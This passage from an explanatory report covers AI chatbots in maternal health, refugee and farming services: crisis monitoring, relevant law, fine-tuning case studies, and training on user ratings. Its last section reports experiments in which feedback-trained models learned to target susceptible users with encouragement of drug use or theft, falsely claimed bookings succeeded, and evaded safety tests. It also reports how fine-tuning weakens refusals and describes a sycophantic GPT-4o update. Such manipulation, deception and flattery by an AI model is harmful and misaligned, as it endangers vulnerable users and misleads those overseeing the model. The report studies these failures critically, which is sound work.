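so up to 57% could stay away before the service did worse than with no review at all. But if review raises the figure for detected cases only from 10% to 12%, the total is 118 and the limit drops to 15%. Watching can therefore be justified only if it leads to real help. An operator that reads everyone's messages and then sends the same helpline number that the chatbot would have sent has taken on all the costs for almost no benefit.

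The people who stay away are also unlikely to be a random sample. People with the most to fear from the authorities, such as those without legal status, have the strongest reason to stop writing, and the logs will show fewer users in crisis but not the reason.

Information about a crisis can also reach the wrong person. A parent who receives an alert may be the reason the teenager is in distress, and a trusted contact chosen two years ago may since have become violent. On a shared phone, a husband could see a follow-up text saying "We are worried about you" and learn that his wife has been asking for help. Records are harder to keep from a state, and an official who obtains the refugee service's records could use what someone wrote during a crisis to question their asylum account or find relatives who stayed behind. Operators can reduce these risks by agreeing with users on a safe time and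 method for follow-up, storing crisis notes separately from names, deleting them on a fixed date and checking before launch which authorities could legally demand them, though it is safest not to keep the notes at all.

Many of these decisions depend on things that users know and designers do not, so the service should consult users before it switches on any monitoring. It should ask who should read a message about suicide, and whether it would matter if that person came from the same community. It should also ask whom to call and whom never to call. The team should talk to women and men separately, in their own languages, include people who have refused to use the service, and tell participants afterwards what it changed. People will disagree, and the majority's view is a poor default if, for example, most men want the service to call a relative and many women are afraid of that. It would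 be safer to contact no one unless the individual has named someone or there is an immediate danger to life, and to explain that exception in advance. The people consulted can help shape these rules, but they cannot consent on behalf of anyone else.

### Legal duties

Most existing law leaves these choices to the operator. Four sets of rules come closest to requiring the kind of monitoring described here.

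| Rules | Dates | Monitoring | Reporting | Users left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system | Required throughout the system's life | Serious incidents, normally within 15 days | Users of systems not classed as high-risk |
| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), medical devices | Incident rules in force; guidance on planned changes final since December 2024 | Mostly recommended | Deaths and serious injuries, normally within 30 days | Users of chatbots not intended for medical use |
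| California, SB 243 | 1 January 2026; annual reports from 1 July 2027 | A protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts | Yearly number of crisis referrals, to the state | Users of customer-service and many other chatbots |
| Washington State, HB 2225 | 1 January 2027 | A protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and self-harm | Yearly number of crisis referrals, published online | Users of chatbots that are not companions |

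Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as it is in use. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the national authority, within 10 days if someone has died. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must monitor it, tell the provider about serious incidents and keep its logs for at least six months. These duties were due to begin in August 2026. As *The National Law Review* reported that July, an amending law postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

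The Act's list of high-risk uses includes emergency patient triage and the examination of asylum claims by public authorities. It probably doesn't cover a chatbot that a charity uses to help refugees fill in forms, or most general-purpose companions and farming advice services. The Act would not protect women who use a maternal health chatbot in India or Kenya unless the system was also on the EU market or its output was used in the EU.

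In the United States, manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a medical device may have caused. The FDA also lets them submit a "predetermined change control plan" with a new AI device, describing the changes they expect to make, how they will test each one and what risks the changes might bring. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This suits a tool that needs adjusting after drift, and it requires the manufacturer to decide in advance what would count as a failed update. But the agency's guidance is not binding, and the law requires continuous monitoring only for some devices, which may help explain why so few registered AI tools have a plan for it. The rules normally don't cover a general chatbot that is not intended for medical use, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms.

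California's law covers "companion chatbots", which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts chatbots that businesses use only for customer service. Operators must have and publish a protocol for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The required protocol covers suicide and self-harm but not psychosis. From July 2027, operators must also tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many such referrals they made in the previous year. The law does not require a person to read any conversation or to follow up afterwards. Washington's law is similar.

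A count of referrals is a poor measure of safety. An operator using the invented classifier would report 10,890 referrals on the loose setting, about 92% of them to people who were not in crisis. On the strict setting, the operator would report only 600 but miss five times as many real emergencies. A regulator who saw only the totals could not tell whether a high number meant more people in distress, a more cautious company or a worse classifier. The reports would be much more informative if they included the classifier's precision, an estimate of missed cases and the results in each language, though small operators would struggle to produce these figures.

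None of the four would have required OpenAI to tell anyone about the Tumbler Ridge account. After the shooting, Canadian ministers said they would regulate if the company did not change. CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic, objects that restricting who can use chatbots would still leave unspecified what a company must do once its own systems have detected alarming behaviour.

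## Adapting a model to local users by fine-tuning

Once reviewers have confirmed a fault, the team has to choose a repair based on where the fault lies. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, can help the model understand how local people write and speak. But it is slow and hard to inspect, and it can damage things that used to work, so a team should first check whether a simpler repair would work.

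### Choosing a repair

| Fault | Repair | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| The document store contains last year's blood-pressure guideline | Correct the document | No help if the model misreads the document |
| The advice is right, but "go to hospital" comes in the last line | Edit the prompt | One edit can alter thousands of other replies |
| The classifier ranks urgent messages above harmless ones but flags too few | Lower the threshold | More false alarms |
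| The classifier's stated probabilities no longer match what happens | Recalibrate | The ranking of messages stays the same |
| The model often misreads local phrases or speech, and many corrected examples exist | Fine-tune | Other behaviour may get worse |
| The errors are dangerous and nobody has a quick repair | Withdraw the feature | Users also lose what worked |

Recalibration is cheap because it leaves the model alone and only converts its probabilities. If p is the stated probability of an emergency, a common method uses recent labelled cases to find two numbers, a and b, for the formula

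ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a + b · ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p′ is the corrected probability. As long as b is positive, the messages stay in the same order. If a message about fog before the eyes scores below a question about eating papaya, neither recalibration nor a new threshold can put the two in the right order. The team then has to change how the system reads messages.

Adapting a system to local users does not always require training. Noora Health, a non-profit whose nurses answer more than 50,000 medical queries a month on WhatsApp in India, used to give an LLM a list of danger signs and ask it to pick out emergencies. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that replaced this one. An LLM now only extracts the symptoms and the patient's circumstances, using 745 everyday phrases that clinicians matched to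 184 symptoms. A set of 231 rules written by clinicians then determines whether the case is an emergency. On 427 held-out messages, the share of emergencies found rose from 56.5% to 81%. The reported results imply that the new system found about 36 more of the 147 emergencies, but missed about 28 and raised about 29 more false alarms than the old one.

Noora Health had enough labelled data to try fine-tuning but chose written rules instead, because its medical staff can read and edit rules but not a policy stored in a model's weights. In one test, the system missed a pregnant woman's reported blood pressure of 167 because the relevant rule covered only women enrolled as high-risk. Clinicians could fix this by widening the rule. They have added 48 rules since the launch in June 2026. Jagga and colleagues report no increase in missed emergencies, but that finding depends on busy nurses noticing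 the misses.

Fine-tuning also needs many examples. Jha and colleagues consider it suitable only where a lot of labelled local data exists, and built their maternal chatbot around a collection of guidelines instead. De Wet, Govender and colleagues, in *Exploring Zoonotic Disease Knowledge Through AI*, tried it with 60 questions and answers about rabies in Sepedi, a South African language. GPT-4o with a short summary of the facts in its prompt scored slightly higher than a fine-tuned GPT-4o. Fine-tuning did improve the weaker Gemini 1.5 Flash. Only one person rated the answers, so the small difference for GPT-4o is weak evidence, but a team with 60 examples should probably try prompting first.

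### From chat logs to a new version

Suppose the charity in India has corrected its documents and prompt, but its chatbot still misreads messages that mix Hindi and English. The charity decides to fine-tune the model on its own logs.

The first step in fine-tuning on users' conversations is to get their permission. HelpMum, a Nigerian non-profit, trained two models partly on conversations from its WhatsApp chatbots. *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare* (Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues, 2026) reports that HelpMum's terms of service allow this use of anonymised conversations. Accepting such terms is weak evidence of consent, so HelpMum should ask each user separately. It has to ask before training, because deleting a message from the logs later will not remove its influence on the model. The only sure way to remove that influence is to retrain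 the model without the message.

Next, the charity removes identifiers. HelpMum deleted the columns with names, phone numbers, user IDs and locations. The messages themselves can still identify people, and a model can sometimes repeat passages from its training data, so Ajibade and colleagues are too confident when they state that nobody could identify a user after the deletion. A person who knows the area should therefore read a sample of the cleaned messages.

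The charity then selects messages and has local experts write or correct the answers. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (Singh, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) describes how Digital Green did this for FarmerChat. Reviewers gave priority to the roughly 20% of question types that make up 70% of the volume, and also looked for unusual questions and ones where the model's uncertainty seemed high. The four reviewers, who had between five and ten years' experience, corrected errors and added local details, such as approved pesticides and planting dates for the Indian state of Bihar. Two reviewers independently scored 20% of the answers, and another 10% of the queue was answers they had already scored, to check whether their standards were changing. The study used 11,966 questions with checked answers, 9,572 of them for training and the rest for validation and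 testing. At ten minutes each, correcting all 11,966 answers would take about 2,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for one person.

Selecting examples by volume is risky for a maternal health service. If one message in 1,000 describes an emergency, 12,000 random examples will include only about 12 emergencies. The charity should add more emergency examples, but if it is training a classifier, they will make emergencies look more common than they are. The classifier's probabilities for emergencies will then be too high, and the team will have to recalibrate them.

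Before training, the charity sets aside test messages from users and dates that do not appear in the training data. Splitting the messages at random is simpler, but it makes the test too easy. If each message has a 20% chance of going into the test set, a woman who has sent ten messages has an 89% chance of appearing in both the training set and the test set. The model can then score well because it has learned how she writes. Holding back the most recent month also tests the model on whatever has changed since the training data ended.

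In training, software adjusts the model to make the approved answers more likely. If x is a user's message and y₁, y₂, … are the successive words of the approved answer, it tries to reduce

L = −Σ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model gives to each word after seeing the message and the words so far. HelpMum and Digital Green both ran through their examples three times. With too many repetitions, a model starts to memorise the examples and does worse on new ones.

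Finally, the charity tests the new version against the old one and releases it to a small share of users. It keeps the old version ready so it can switch back within minutes.

### Low-rank adaptation

Adjusting every weight in a model with billions of them takes expensive hardware and produces a complete new copy to store. Low-rank adaptation, usually shortened to LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition. Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices, which are grids of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. For a matrix W, the method uses

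W′ = W + BA,

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. At rank 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Full fine-tuning would adjust 4,096 × 4,096 ≈ 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA trains only

8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536,

or about 0.4% as many.

Rank 1 is the simplest case. A is then a single row a, B is a single column b, and for an input x the addition equals

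BAx = b · (a · x).

The number a · x measures how closely the input matches the pattern a, and the larger it is, the more of b the model adds to its output. One pair might match phrases like "heavy head" and shift the output towards what the model already produces for "severe headache". Rank 8 allows eight pairs in each matrix, though they rarely have such a clear meaning.

B starts at zero, so when training begins, W′ equals W and the model behaves as before. Most software multiplies BA by a constant that controls the strength of the change. This constant was 2 for FarmerChat. HelpMum used rank 16, which has twice as many trained values as rank 8.

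A team can store the addition as a small file and remove it to get the old model back exactly. A small file can still change the model a lot, because the rank limits how many patterns the addition can use, not how strongly it acts on them. The addition fits only the model it was trained on, so if the charity moves to a newer model, it has to train and test a new addition.

### FarmerChat's results in Bihar

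Digital Green broke its experts' answers into 110,723 "golden facts", each a single instruction, such as how much urea to apply to rice 21 days after transplanting. The fine-tuned model lists the relevant facts, and a second model turns them into a friendly reply. Recall is the share of the experts' facts that the fine-tuned model lists, and precision is the share of its listed facts that match the experts'.

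Fine-tuning raised GPT-4o Mini's recall on 1,197 held-out questions from 26.2% to 50.3% (the Center for Global Development reports this as a rise from 0.26 to above 0.5). An expert answer has about nine facts on average, so the model went from including two or three of them to four or five. In a blind comparison with no option to choose a tie, agronomists preferred the fine-tuned model's answer in 203 of 308 cases.

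After fine-tuning, precision (the share of facts in the replies that matched the experts' answers) fell from 64.3% to 53.3%. Singh and colleagues report that fine-tuned models also give about 40% more facts per reply. Where the old replies had 100 facts, about 36 of which did not match, the new replies would have 140, about 65 of which did not match. Many of the extra facts may be true, since no expert lists everything. Singh and colleagues accept the lower precision because they consider a missing dose or precaution more dangerous than an imprecise extra fact. That is reasonable for planting advice, but a wrong pesticide dose can poison someone. In replies to 200 pesticide questions, they found that the fine-tuned system made about three statements that contradicted the experts, compared with about six without fine-tuning. These counts are too small to show that fine-tuning made the system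 safer.

The gains were also uneven. Singh and colleagues combine recall and precision into an F1 score, which is high only when both are high. The fine-tuned model averaged 58.5% on maize and 47.1% on vegetables, but only 22.7% on questions about when to harvest vegetables. The breakdown split 211 questions among 19 combinations of crop and topic, about 11 each, so the score for any one combination is rough. But vegetables are varied and had less training data, so a weakness on them is plausible. A farmer who grows vegetables would benefit less than the headline figure suggests.

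Adding more data did not always help:

| Dataset used to fine-tune GPT-4o Mini | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.2% | 64.3% |
| 12,000 examples checked by experts | 50.3% | 53.3% |
| 42,000 from mixed sources | 39.3% | 54.0% |
| 62,000 from mixed sources | 23.6% | 54.9% |
| 130,000 from mixed sources | 43.8% | 66.2% |

The mixed sets included synthetic answers, many written by other language models. With 62,000 examples, recall was lower than with no fine-tuning. Singh and colleagues suggest that a very large set can make up for poor individual examples, but they have not tested this explanation directly. An organisation with a limited budget would be safer paying experts to correct a few thousand answers than generating tens of thousands.

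The results do not show that a fine-tuned model beats today's general models, because the comparison included no leading model from 2026. The best untuned model tested, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro from 2024, already had a recall of 42.1%. Digital Green also split its questions by crop and type, not by farmer and date, so the scores may be somewhat too high.

### Jacaranda Health and IDinsight

Jacaranda Health, a Kenyan non-profit, runs PROMPTS, a text-message service for pregnant women and new mothers. *A Continual Pre-training Approach to Tele-Triaging Pregnant Women in Kenya* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that sorts messages into 58 subjects, such as bleeding or a baby's fever. Experts gave each subject a risk score so that the helpdesk could answer the most urgent messages first. The team trained an existing multilingual model on 939,819 unlabelled messages to adapt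 it to mixed Swahili and English, then on messages that helpdesk staff had labelled.

The model scored a weighted F1 of 0.774 on a random fifth of 107,714 labelled messages, compared with 0.671 for Jacaranda's earlier system, which translated everything into English. Common subjects count for more in a weighted score, so it measures performance on rare emergencies poorly. Precision for bleeding rose from 0.596 to 0.783, but precision measures false alarms, not missed cases. Because the split was random, messages from the same woman could appear in both the training and test sets.

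The team then compared the two systems in live use for two weeks, asking women whether an automated reply had answered their question. The new model did better on the five subjects that Zhang and colleagues highlight, with its largest lead, 40%, on jaundice in newborns. But they chose the subjects where its lead was largest, and the new model's 2,753 messages average fewer than 50 per subject. A "yes" also measures the woman's satisfaction rather than the accuracy of the advice.

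These results are out of date because Jacaranda now uses a newer model, UlizaMama, a version of Meta's Llama 3. *Building Maternal Health LLMs for Low-Resource Settings* (2025) reports that UlizaMama answers over 12,000 maternal health queries a day in Kenya and that an automated auditor checks its replies. Nurses take over when the service identifies a risk, according to The Agency Fund, which helps fund the project. The number of queries shows that women use the service, but it is still unknown whether the model answers better than a current general model with a good prompt.

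The case for fine-tuning is stronger in speech recognition. The Agency Fund's *Agency Fund Accelerator* reports that Jacaranda's fine-tuned Swahili speech models cut the word error rate from 89% to 15%. This rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words the caller said. At 89%, the system would be useless, however good the model that writes the answer. At 15%, a 20-word question still has three errors on average. In Swahili, "the baby is moving" and "the baby is not moving" can differ by a single word, so Jacaranda should measure errors on danger signs separately. Some developers of Swahili voice services now combine Jacaranda's speech model with a newer general model that writes the reply, which may be a better use of local training than fine-tuning the whole system.

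IDinsight, a research organisation, built a classifier to identify urgent messages for MomConnect, South Africa's national messaging service for mothers. *Enhancing Maternal Healthcare* (Zhao and Samey) explains that sending such sensitive messages to an outside company is not always possible or wise, so the team wanted a small model that could run on cheap hardware. The team used Google's Gemini models to write about 13,000 invented messages, modelled on some 4,000 real ones, and fine-tuned Gemma-2, a model with two billion weights. Generating the data cost about $50.

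On 3,000 held-out messages, the fine-tuned model beat GPT-3.5-Turbo but did worse than GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both released in 2024. General models had overtaken it by the time IDinsight published the result, and their lead has probably grown since. The remaining argument for a small model is that an organisation can run it without sending each message outside the organisation, but IDinsight did use Gemini to analyse a sample of real messages when preparing the training data.

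Another weakness of the data was that a second model had discarded invented messages that did not clearly match their labels. When Zhao and Samey read the classifier's mistakes, they found several messages whose urgency was unclear. A woman who does not know which symptoms matter is likely to write messages like these, so the filtering may have removed the most useful training examples.

### What can get worse

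HelpMum's two models show how much the results of fine-tuning can differ. Both started from the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Two doctors rated replies to 100 questions on maternal health and 100 on vaccination, without knowing which model had written each one. The table shows the problems they flagged.

| Problem | Maternal, before | Maternal, after | Vaccination, before | Vaccination, after |
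|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 4 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Safety concerns | 8 | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| Unsuited to local conditions | 2 | 1 | 6 | 16 |
| Total | 14 | 7 | 13 | 38 |

The evidence for the deterioration is stronger than the evidence for the improvement. If fine-tuning had made no difference and the flags were independent, a split as uneven as 14 to 7 would occur about 19% of the time, and one as uneven as 38 to 13 less than 0.1% of the time. Both doctors may have flagged the same answers, which would somewhat weaken the evidence in each case. They worked for HelpMum, but that gave them no obvious reason to exaggerate the faults of its own model.

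About two-thirds of the new safety concerns involved keeping vaccines cold. One doctor noted that the model underestimated how quickly staff must use a mixed vaccine during a power cut. Local training is meant to improve this kind of advice. Ajibade and colleagues point to the training data as a likely cause. GPT-4o wrote about 89% of the vaccination examples from web pages and clinicians contributed none, whereas clinicians prepared about 32% of the maternal examples. The vaccination set was also a quarter the size of the maternal set, so the study cannot separate the effect of data quality from that of quantity.

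An overall rating would have hidden the problem, because the average score for vaccination fell by only 5% and the doctors had almost no general preference between the two models. A team that chose by asking experts which version they preferred could have released the more dangerous one.

Fine-tuning can also weaken abilities that the training examples never use, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. A model trained on Hindi and English questions may get worse at Telugu. A fine-tuned model may also apply local knowledge in the wrong place. Digital Green's training questions came from Bihar, but FarmerChat also serves farmers in Kenya. Singh and colleagues note that rice has different pests there and the government has different pesticide rules. A model fine-tuned for Bihar might recommend that a Kenyan farmer use a product that is not approved in Kenya.

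Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests. In 2023, researchers found that fine-tuning a chat model on ordinary, harmless examples could make it more willing to help with dangerous requests, though the effect was usually smaller than with deliberately harmful examples. One likely reason is that developers instil refusals through training, so further training can undo them. If all 12,000 new examples answer the question fully, every training step rewards answering rather than refusing.

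In 2025, researchers reported that training a model on insecure computer code could make it give harmful replies on unrelated subjects. To prevent fine-tuning from causing a loss of safety, researchers have tried mixing refusals into the training data, limiting how far the weights can move and removing examples that seem likely to weaken safety. These methods reduce the loss in tests, but the finished model still needs to be tested.

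The tests have to be in the users' language. *Cross-lingual bias in large language models* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 refused 169 prompts in English and none in Swahili. The model had not been fine-tuned for Swahili, and some of the English refusals may have been unnecessary. But a team that tests refusals only in English could approve a model with almost no working refusals in its users' language. Some refusals are also specific to a region. Jha and colleagues' chatbot must not speculate about the sex of a fetus, a rule that matters in India and that a general safety test would probably leave out.

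### When to release the new version

A fine-tuned model should improve service for the people it is meant to help without making anyone less safe. In practice, the team could release it only if it meets four conditions:

1. On held-out messages from new users and later dates, it does better than the old version for the intended group, by more than chance would explain.
2. It does not repeatedly fail any emergency or refusal case that the old version handled correctly, in any language or region the service covers.
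3. It meets a fixed minimum on those cases, even if the old version did not.
4. It also does better than a current general model with a good prompt and the same documents.

The third condition is necessary because a model that never refuses requests in Swahili cannot get worse at refusing them. The fourth guards against spending a year on a model that is already out of date.

The word "repeatedly" matters because replies vary from run to run. If the safety set has 300 cases and the new version has a 0.5% chance of failing each one at random, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰ = 78%, so a rule that allowed no failures would block most good versions. The team can instead rerun each failed case 20 times on both versions and have a clinician read the replies. Even a version that fails none of 300 emergencies could still miss 1% of similar ones, by the rule of three, and with only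 30 cases in Punjabi it could miss almost 10% of those.

By this rule, HelpMum's vaccination model clearly fails. FarmerChat's model meets the first condition in Bihar, but a handful of contradictions in 200 pesticide replies is too little evidence to judge the second. The comparison with a current general model is not yet public.

A strict rule can also delay benefits. Suppose a new triage classifier finds 36 emergencies that the old one missed but misses two that the old one found. The rule blocks the new classifier, so women whose emergencies only it detects go without help. The team could instead run both classifiers and pass a case to a nurse if either flags it. Nurses would read more false alarms, but the service would catch the 36 without missing the two. This works for flags, which can be combined, but not for a chatbot's replies, because the team has to choose one to send.

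### Who controls the model and who pays for it

A model that works in the local language can still serve outsiders' purposes rather than its users'. In *Harnessing AI for Humanitarian Impact*, Mandefro (2026) reviews 11 projects for NetHope, a group of aid organisations, and argues that communities need a say over data, design and testing, or fine-tuning may produce tools that are "technically localized but still misaligned with local realities". The review relies largely on the projects' own reports, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how common it is.

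FarmerChat shows why the objection is serious. Its reviewers included agricultural officers and people who train farmers, most of them based in Bihar, so the answers were backed by local expertise. But recall measures agreement with those experts. If they recommend 120 kg of urea per hectare and a farmer can afford only 40 kg, a model that repeats the recommendation gets a perfect recall score but leaves her no better off. If farmers had helped set the goals, they might have asked for a score that accounts for whether they can afford to follow the advice.

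Digital Green has published its expert-checked questions and answers, and The Global Health Network describes Jacaranda's UlizaLlama, a Swahili language model, as open source. Other local teams can build on this work without paying for it, but so can a foreign company with no obligations to the farmers and mothers. Openness alone does not give these users control. An operator could give it to them by letting a panel of users decide what their messages may be used for, who may receive the data and whether a new version is ready for release.

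Such a panel should not decide everything. In Nigeria, a false rumour that vaccines cause infertility has put many families off vaccination, and a model should not repeat the rumour just because many people believe it. In India, some families would like a chatbot to guess the sex of a fetus, but models are meant to refuse in order to protect girls. Clinicians should decide what is medically true and safe, while users are better judges of which problems matter, which advice they can follow and what they are willing to share.

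Teams often decide based on cost before they settle these questions. Training can be cheap. IDinsight's dataset cost $50, though each training run also took 36 to 48 hours on expensive hardware. Upkeep costs more because it is ongoing. If a revised guideline affects 5% of 12,000 training answers, experts have to correct 600 of them, which takes 100 hours at ten minutes each. The team then has to retrain the model and repeat every safety test in every language. Switching to a new base model requires another round of training and testing. The Agency Fund found that many non-profits lack the capacity even to keep track of new models and prices.

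Short grants rarely cover this work. Mandefro gives the example of DEEP, a platform for analysing humanitarian data, which closed in 2024 after its funding ended and its main partners moved to other tools. A fine-tuned chatbot can fail in a worse way if nobody maintains it or switches it off, because it will go on giving out old advice. An organisation with money for only one year would usually do better to improve its documents, prompts and rules, which the next team can read and correct. If it does fine-tune, it should set aside enough money at the start to maintain the model, or to close the service safely and tell users where else to get help.

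## What happens when a model is trained on user ratings

Developers have a reason to train on user ratings instead of experts' corrections, because the ratings are free and the corrections are expensive. But ratings that are useful for finding faults can be dangerous when a model is trained to maximize them.

### Finding faults and earning ratings

A team can train a model on user ratings without anyone reading the conversations to judge what went wrong. When a team uses ratings to find faults, a person makes that judgement after a thumbs-down, so a misleading rating wastes only a few minutes of their time. In reinforcement learning, the usual training method, the model writes replies, a reward signal scores them, and software adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. Because users rate so few replies, developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict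 the rating a reply would get. Training then rewards any reply that pleases users, whether or not it is true or safe.

Suppose 1,000 people write to a support chatbot about gambling, and all rate the reply. Of these, 980 give a thumbs-up to sound advice and a thumbs-down to encouragement to gamble. The other 20 do the opposite.

| The chatbot's policy | Thumbs-up | People encouraged to gamble |
|---|---|---|
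| Sound advice for everyone | 980 (98%) | 0 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 20 (2%) | 1,000 |
| Encouragement for the 20 only | 1,000 (100%) | 20 |
| Encouragement for anyone who writes "you're the only one I can talk to" | 986 (98.6%) | 26 |

The last row assumes that 16 of the 20 users who reward encouragement write this phrase, and 10 of the other 980. If q is the probability that a user will reward encouragement, encouraging that user scores higher than sound advice when q is above one half. When the chatbot has no information about a user, q is 2%, so sound advice scores higher. For a user who writes the phrase, q is 16/26, or 62%, so encouragement scores higher. A chatbot that can tell users apart even roughly therefore scores highest by harming some of them, including the ten who write the phrase but want sound advice.

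The team would see the average rating rise, and an A/B test would favour the new version. A reviewer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of missing all 20 harmful ones in the third row. The incentive also remains if vulnerable users rate less often than others. As long as some of them rate, the model still gets the most thumbs-up by treating them differently, though training may take longer to produce this behaviour.

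### The 2024 experiments with simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training produces this result. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 opening situations. In each round, the model answered a sample of them, and another language model played the user and scored the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top-scoring sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on both, and repeated this with the new version until the scores levelled off.

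They used four settings and at first made every simulated user reward the harmful behaviour.

| Setting | Situation | Behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user describes a harmful habit and wants approval | The model encouraged drug use, violence or theft |
| Bookings | The booking tool fails, but the user cannot see this | The model claimed that the booking had succeeded, or tried to put the user off |
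| Advice on risky actions | The user is unsure whether to try something such as gambling | The model left out the drawbacks, and more users went ahead |
| Politics | The user's question reveals an opinion | The model agreed strongly, however extreme the opinion |

In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit asked whether she could take medicine from work, sell it and replace it after a win. The trained model praised her plan and told her how to keep anyone from noticing. Such behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. It appeared in three sizes of Google's Gemma-2 as well as in Llama.

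In the next experiment, only some of the therapy users were susceptible. Background notes described the susceptible users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the rest as independent. Even when only 2% were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in that group while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

A note that calls a user gullible is an unusually easy clue, so the researchers tried other clues, with half the users susceptible. When the only clue was whether a user's favourite colour was red or blue, the model learned to treat the two groups differently even faster. When the opening messages were identical, the model had to rely on how users responded, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others. As in the gambling example, an imperfect clue also put at risk people who would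 not have rewarded the harmful reply.

Two attempts to prevent the harm had limited success. The first mixed standard safety examples into every round. Even when these made up 75% of the training data, the harmful behaviour in therapy talk fell only slightly, even though the model did better on safety benchmarks. A developer who relied on the benchmarks would have believed the problem was shrinking.

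The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to find and remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, though none of the four versions of the filter was clearly the best. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the model still became harmful by training on borderline conversations that the filter let through. In the booking setting, the model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead steered users away from booking. This is harder to detect because users may never learn that a warning about the weather was an excuse, whereas they will eventually discover that a ticket doesn't exist.

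Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no change, even in models trained entirely on users who rewarded harm. When only 2% of users were susceptible, any difference from the original model disappeared. These tests ask general questions that lack the clues the model responds to, so an outside evaluator without access to the training conversations could approve a dangerous model. Reading the model's reasoning would not reliably reveal the problem either, because when the researchers had it write out its reasoning before replying, the text almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

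The experiments show that training on ratings can produce targeted harm, but not how often this happens in real services. A language model supplied the ratings, and real people may react differently. In the simulations, the booking tool always failed, and users who tried a risky activity had a good experience, which raised their later ratings. Most commercial developers also combine ratings with other rewards that might suppress the harmful behaviour. No real person followed the advice, so the study did not measure injury, debt or addiction. Williams and colleagues judged a version with real users too costly and ethically difficult.

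Real ratings are also much scarcer. If 2% of users are susceptible and users rate 2% of conversations, a service with 10,000 conversations would receive about four ratings from susceptible users, which is probably too few for a model to learn from. A developer with 100 million conversations would receive about 40,000, so the risk is greater with the large developers whose models small services use.

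### Training on real users' reactions

Later work has tested this kind of training on live services. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained a chat model partly to earn "love" reactions, and randomly assigned users to the old version or one of two new ones. It reports that love reactions rose by 9.7% with moderate training and by 28% with stronger training. The largest increases were in role play, relationship support and companionship, where users may be lonely or upset, and where liking a reply doesn't mean the advice was good. The strongly trained version also began to end conversations unnecessarily.

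*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a Meta model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. It concludes that models that predict users' reactions were unsuitable as a direct reward. Users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and pleasantries are common, so a model trained on thumbs-up learns to score flattery highly. Users also tend to reward a final answer and ignore the clarifying question that made it possible, so the models scored long answers above questions. Favouring answers over questions could be dangerous in a maternal health chatbot, which may need to ask who has a fever before it can give safe advice.

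Meta still predicts whether users would give a reply a thumbs-up or continue the chat, but uses these predictions only as extra scores when choosing which of several replies to use as training examples. This reduces the pressure to please users but does not remove it.

Training went too far with version 12. Meta's main reward model, which was trained on paid annotators' choices, scored the new version's replies above the old version's 70.7% of the time in users' conversations, but only 43.7% of the time in conversations with internal testers. People who used the service then used it 2.9% less. Nie and colleagues now regard a preference rate above 65% from the reward model as a warning.

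That warning works when a version scores well but people use it less. It would not detect a harmful reply that makes people chat more, because both the score and usage would rise. For example, a man who writes all night about his missing brother would count as a success on Meta's measure of engagement.

Reward models can also go out of date. Nie and colleagues tested older reward models on later batches of interactive chats and found that their accuracy in predicting annotators' choices was usually only 50–55%, little better than guessing. A team that trains on predicted ratings therefore has to monitor for drift in both the reward model and the model trained on its predictions.

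Users can also try to corrupt a model deliberately. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users was enough to spread false information through a model trained on that feedback.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure involving ratings affected ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o over two days, 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive acts. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness when asked by a user pretending to have an eating disorder.

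OpenAI published two explanations within a week. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, said the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One of the changes added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

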